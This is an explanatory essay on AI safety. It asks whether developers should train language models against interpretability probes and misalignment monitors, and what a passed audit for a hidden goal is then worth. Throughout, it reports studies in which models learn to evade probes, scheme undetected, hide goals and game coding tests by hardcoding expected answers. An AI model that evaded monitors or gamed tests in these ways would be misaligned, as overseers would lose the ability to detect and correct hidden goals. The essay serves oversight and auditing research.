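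Critics of the pragmatic approach worry that work on improving safety scores will displace work on understanding models. Interpretability research takes a lot of resources, and if every project has to beat prompting, those that don't will be dropped, however much they teach researchers about the model. Natural language autoencoders illustrate this concern. They help in audits, but they can't show which part of an activation led to which sentence, and they may describe something that isn't there.

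This worry is justified for some scores but not others. A score that measures how much behaviour changes would favour the sycophancy direction that nobody could interpret. But researchers can also score understanding by testing whether an auditor identifies a planted goal, or whether an explanation predicts a failure like the one with long lists. Pragmatic interpretability is therefore compatible with what auditors need, as long as researchers score understanding separately from control.

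### The case against training on a reading

Once a reading of a model's internals is useful, developers will be tempted to train on it. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 objection: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Penalizing a model whenever a detector finds a bad thought may lead to fewer bad thoughts or to bad thoughts that are harder to detect, since either change lowers the penalty.

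Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the method that produced it or on the technique they use to analyse that method. Otherwise, they lose their way of finding out when the model is misbehaving. On this view, interpretability should serve as a held-out test, kept separate from training.

MacDermott (2025) illustrates the difference with numbers in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*. Suppose 90% of a developer's training ideas produce misaligned models, and a test passes 90% of aligned models but only 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones would pass, so a developer who tries ideas at random until a model passes gets an aligned one half the time.

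Now suppose the developer adds a penalty for failing the test, and a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass. Almost every model will then pass, and the chance that a passing model is aligned will stay at about 10%. MacDermott says this second result is likely but not proven, because it depends on training finding the small change.

The 50% figure also depends on the ideas succeeding or failing independently, and a commenter points out that they may not. Suppose there is an even chance that alignment is hard and none of the ideas work, and otherwise 20% of them do. The average is still 10%. But if alignment is hard, the model that eventually passes is always misaligned. Otherwise it is aligned 69% of the time, so the overall chance of an aligned model is about 35%. Keeping the test out of training still helps a lot, but less than it would if the ideas were independent.

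### What a passed audit is worth

The same arithmetic applies to an audit for a hidden goal. Suppose 10% of models trained a certain way have one, and an audit catches 80% of those but also raises a false alarm on 10% of the others. Of 1,000 models, 20 with a hidden goal would pass, along with 810 without one. A pass lowers the chance of a hidden goal from 10% to 20/830, or 2.4%.

Training through internals can change both the chance that a model has a hidden goal and the chance that the audit finds it. These figures show some of the possibilities:

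| Effect of training | Hidden goal before audit | Audit catches | Models that pass | Hidden goal after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | 10% | 80% | 83.0% | 2.4% |
| Weakens the audit only | 10% | 20% | 89.0% | 9.0% |
| Weakens the audit and removes most goals | 2% | 20% | 89.8% | 1.8% |
| Removes most goals only | 2% | 80% | 88.6% | 0.5% |

If training only weakens the audit, a pass means almost nothing. If it also cuts the share of models with hidden goals to 2%, the model that passes is slightly safer than it would have been without the training, even though the audit is much worse. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, makes this point in general terms. The odds of a hidden goal after a pass are

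odds before the audit × (chance of passing with a goal / chance of passing without one)

In the table, weakening the audit multiplies the fraction in brackets by four, from 0.2/0.9 to 0.8/0.9. To offset this, training has to cut the odds of a hidden goal by more than a factor of four, which brings the share of models with hidden goals below about 2.7%.

However, the weakened audit can't show whether training removed hidden goals. The pass rate is 89.0% if training removed none of them and 89.8% if it removed most. A developer would need thousands of separately trained models to tell these rates apart, and usually has only one. A developer who claims that training made the model safer therefore needs other evidence. A failed audit also becomes less informative. Before the training, 47% of the models that failed would have had a hidden goal. With the weakened audit, the figure is 18% if training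 removed no goals.

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* adds a warning about monitors that raise many alarms. It divides the models that training might produce into aligned models, weak schemers that the monitor catches and strong schemers that it misses. Suppose the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. If training only eliminates the weak schemers, the share of aligned models rises to 86%, but the share of strong schemers rises too, to 14%. To keep strong schemers at 10% or less, training must also increase the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers by a factor of at least 1 + 30/60 = 1.5. The more often the monitor raises an alarm, the larger this factor has to be.

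This argument against training is weaker than it appears because, as a commenter notes, a developer who discards every model that the monitor catches and starts again gets the same 86% and 14%. The strong schemers stay at 10% only if the developer also keeps the weak ones, which could be useful for research but is not a plausible plan for deployment. Still, removing every visible problem, whether by training or by discarding models, leaves a higher proportion of invisible ones.

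### Do misbehaviour and legibility fall at the same rate?

Yudkowsky objects that training has both effects, but he doesn't say how large each one is. williawa (2026), in *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, argues that some methods could remove a lot of misbehaviour while reducing legibility very little. Reinforcement learning favours some of a model's existing behaviours over others. If a probe is accurate at the start, nearly all the attempts it doesn't flag are honest, so training mostly reinforces honesty.

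Suppose a model cheats in 50 of 100 attempts, and the probe flags 48 of these and no honest ones. Training on only the 52 unflagged attempts, 2 of which cheat, could reduce cheating from 50% to about 4%. But all the remaining cheating would be the kind the probe misses, so the probe's detection rate would drop from 96% to zero without any change in how the model represents cheating. This example supports both Williawa's view about the amount of misbehaviour and Yudkowsky's view about the monitor.

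The improvement may not last, either. Suppose cheating always passes the coding tests and honest work passes half the time. If each round of training favours each strategy in proportion to its pass rate, the ratio of hidden cheating to honest work doubles every round. It starts at 1 to 25 and reaches 32 to 25 after five rounds. Williawa's argument is therefore strongest when honest work earns about as much reward as undetected cheating.

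Experiments broadly fit this pattern. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) describes one that rewarded models for harmful answers that evaded a probe. The models had no honest way to get a high reward, and they learned to evade the probe. In the hallucination experiment by Prasad and colleagues, a model could do well by correcting itself, and the probe kept working. The detector's strength also matters. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) cites a study in which models mostly became honest when a lie detector caught more than about 80% of lies, but learned to evade it when it caught fewer than about 70%.

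All of this assumes a detached score. If the score is attached, williawa expects the model to learn to evade the probe, because slightly rotating one direction is much easier than unlearning a complicated habit.

### Replies from people who want to do the research

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who argues that the ban on training on internals is arbitrary. All alignment training optimizes an imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and developers already train on outputs that look good to a judge. Internals might make it easier to specify things that outputs don't show, such as whether a model did something for the right reason or only because it noticed that it was in training. Nanda doesn't know whether training on internals is safe, and wants researchers to investigate before anyone rules it out.

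Bronson Schoen answers that developers who train on outputs can still check the model's written reasoning, and those who train on the reasoning can still check its internals. But if they train on the internals and the bad behaviour disappears, they have nothing left to check. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any technique that works unless somebody has already shown that it hides misbehaviour, which wrongly puts the burden of proof on those who doubt the technique.

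Nanda replies that internals offer more than one test, so if a linear probe stops working, a nonlinear probe or an activation oracle may still work. The evidence supports Nanda for concepts that have a name and labelled examples. After Fel and colleagues penalized sycophancy, a refitted probe still separated apologies from firm replies well, although their test was easy. Schoen's objection is stronger for a hidden goal that nobody has named, because there are no labelled examples for refitting a probe.

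Nanda does worry about one method, retraining the probe every hundred steps or so during training. A model trained against a fixed probe can still represent the concept in another way that a new probe can find, but training against a probe that keeps following the concept might eventually produce a model that no probe can read. Regularly refreshing the direction was what made the penalty work so well on the bird photographs, so the method that gives better control could also make the model harder to audit.

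Goodfire hopes to avoid much of the conflict through what it calls intentional design. In one example, a model trains on maths solutions written in pirate speak and learns both the maths and the style. The developer splits the weight update into labelled SAE features, then keeps the mathematical part and drops the pirate part. Simply deleting the pirate directions eventually fails, as blocking a labelled direction did with emergent misalignment. Goodfire aims to avoid "fighting backprop" by giving training an acceptable way to fit the data rather than only blocking the unwanted one.

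Intentional design would make control depend on legibility, since developers can only choose between lessons that are accurately labeled. That would give them a reason to keep internals readable. But a wrong label could lead them to drop the wrong lesson, and Goodfire says that keeping labels accurate as the model changes is an unsolved problem.

Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models but thinks a different design could avoid the problem. Byrnes argues that believing a distant friend is suffering can itself be unpleasant, so something in the human brain must read beliefs and turn them into rewards. People don't lose the ability to recognize suffering as a result, because the rewards directly update only what they want, while a separate process updates what they believe.

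In a later correction, Byrnes noted that if such a system happens to come up with a deceptive plan that doesn't trigger the alarm, the reward will still teach it to repeat that plan. Separating beliefs from desires removes only the direct pressure to create such a plan, and language models don't have that separation. A commenter suggests confining these updates to particular weights, but nobody knows whether suitable weights exist. For now, this is an idea for future systems and doesn't justify training current ones on their internals.

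### Reserving tools for the audit

The most popular compromise is to train with some tools and audit with others. Goodfire proposes dividing them by how much compute they use. Training needs tools that use little compute because they run at every step. An audit happens once, so it can use slower tools that need more compute, such as activation oracles or agents that investigate the model at length. The division is sensible, but many tools share assumptions about how models represent concepts. Goodfire acknowledges that this limits how different the two sets can be.

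After training, the auditor needs to know how well the reserved tool finds what the training tool missed. Suppose the reserved tool catches 80% of hidden goals overall but only 30% of those the training tool misses. If only those goals remain after training, the audit's detection rate is 30%. Developers could estimate this rate by training test models against one tool and checking them with another. A commenter on *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* doubts that enough independent tools exist to do this well today.

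A reserved tool can also stop working even if nobody trains against it. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* describes a coding experiment in which ordinary reinforcement learning, with no probe in the reward, taught models to write the expected test answers into their programs. The AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, apparently because the models came to represent this kind of cheating as acceptable. A new probe trained on examples of the cheating itself detected it perfectly. An auditor therefore has to test a reserved tool on the final model before relying on it.

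A tool kept out of training also becomes less reliable if developers repeatedly use it to decide whether to retrain. If a training method always produces a hidden goal and the audit catches 80% of them, a developer who keeps retraining until a model passes will need five attempts on average, and the model that passes will still have a hidden goal. The auditor should ask how many earlier versions failed and what the developer changed after each failure.

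### Frozen copies and new probes

Prasad and colleagues computed rewards on a frozen copy of the original model. This is one of the safer options, and williawa ranks it above scoring the trained model directly. But the trained model's activations can still drift for other reasons, so a frozen copy protects the reward more than the audit.

Refitting a probe and testing it again is the most direct check. A developer should do this with examples the probe hasn't seen and, if possible, on a second model trained without the internal penalty. Without the second model, it is hard to tell the penalty's effects from those of ordinary training.

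In a related case, OpenAI found that it had accidentally shown some graders its models' written reasoning during training. It reported that a measure of how well monitors could use the reasoning stayed fairly constant. It also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and found no difference, but it didn't do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* considers this moderately strong evidence against serious damage, because it rules out a large, easily measured effect. A smaller effect could have gone unnoticed, and it might be enough for a model to hide a goal.

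### What auditors need to know

Disclosing that training used internals is the least burdensome of the compromises and the hardest to argue against. An auditor who doesn't know about such training can misjudge a result badly. In the table, that auditor would see a pass and report a 2.4% chance of a hidden goal when the true figure might be 9.0%. With disclosure, the audit is no better at detecting hidden goals, but the auditor knows not to trust the usual detection rate.

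A useful disclosure would identify the probes or directions the developer used, their layers, and whether gradients flowed through them. It would also include the labelled examples used to derive them and specify whether they stayed fixed or were updated as the model changed. Even an honest developer may get these details wrong. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research warns that a developer can easily apply training pressure to properties it meant to hold out, and then be misled by its own evaluations. Auditors should therefore ask for training records and code as well as a statement of what the developer intended.

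The developer should also hand over the last version of the model from before training on internals. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* also proposes that companies evaluate this earlier version, release it alongside the new one and do no further capability training after training on internals. The author worries that later training would teach the model its bad habits again in a form that is harder to see.

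Evaluating the earlier version would give the auditor a model whose internals nobody has optimized. If the auditor finds a hidden goal in it, they know what to look for in the new version and have labelled examples to help. If the earlier version passes, the result applies to the new one only to the extent that later training didn't introduce a new goal. That is more plausible when the training on internals was short and came last than when it ran alongside the rest of training.
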